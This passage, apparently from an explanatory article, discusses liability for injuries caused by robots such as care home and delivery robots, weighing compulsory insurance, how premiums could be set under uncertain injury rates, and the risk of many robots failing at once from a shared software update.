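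The method could direct attention away from the nearest human, who Mukherjee and Chang say may be blamed regardless of how much control they had. But a neural network may have calculated a risk that no engineer saw, so the court would still need evidence of what the engineers knew or should have tested.

### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance could ensure that money is available even if a robot's manufacturer goes bankrupt. It could also encourage safer machines because, as Htin points out, a company will adopt a precaution that costs less than it saves in premiums. Insurers that collect claims from many care homes might also notice a fault that each home has seen only once.

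This depends on insurers being able to estimate the risk, and no country has reliable figures on how often robots injure people. At 0.05 injuries a year and €40,000 per injury, the medicine robot's premium would have to be €2,000 a year before the insurer's costs and profit. If the true injury rate could be ten times higher or lower, that figure could be anywhere from €200 to €20,000. An insurer that can't tell a safe robot from a dangerous one may charge the same for both, so the premium would give buyers no reason to choose the safer one.

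Robots that share software can also fail together. A faulty update could injure people in hundreds of care homes on the same day, whereas one driver's mistake usually doesn't make thousands of others crash. The robots' insurer would therefore need large reserves or its own insurance against such an event, and might limit its total payout for injuries caused by any one update.

A law could begin with the machines most likely to injure people who never chose to be near them, such as care home robots and pavement delivery robots. It could require the insurer to pay first, as Britain does for self-driving vehicles. The insurer would need the robot's logs to recover the money afterwards, so it could refuse to cover any robot whose manufacturer would not share them after an accident.
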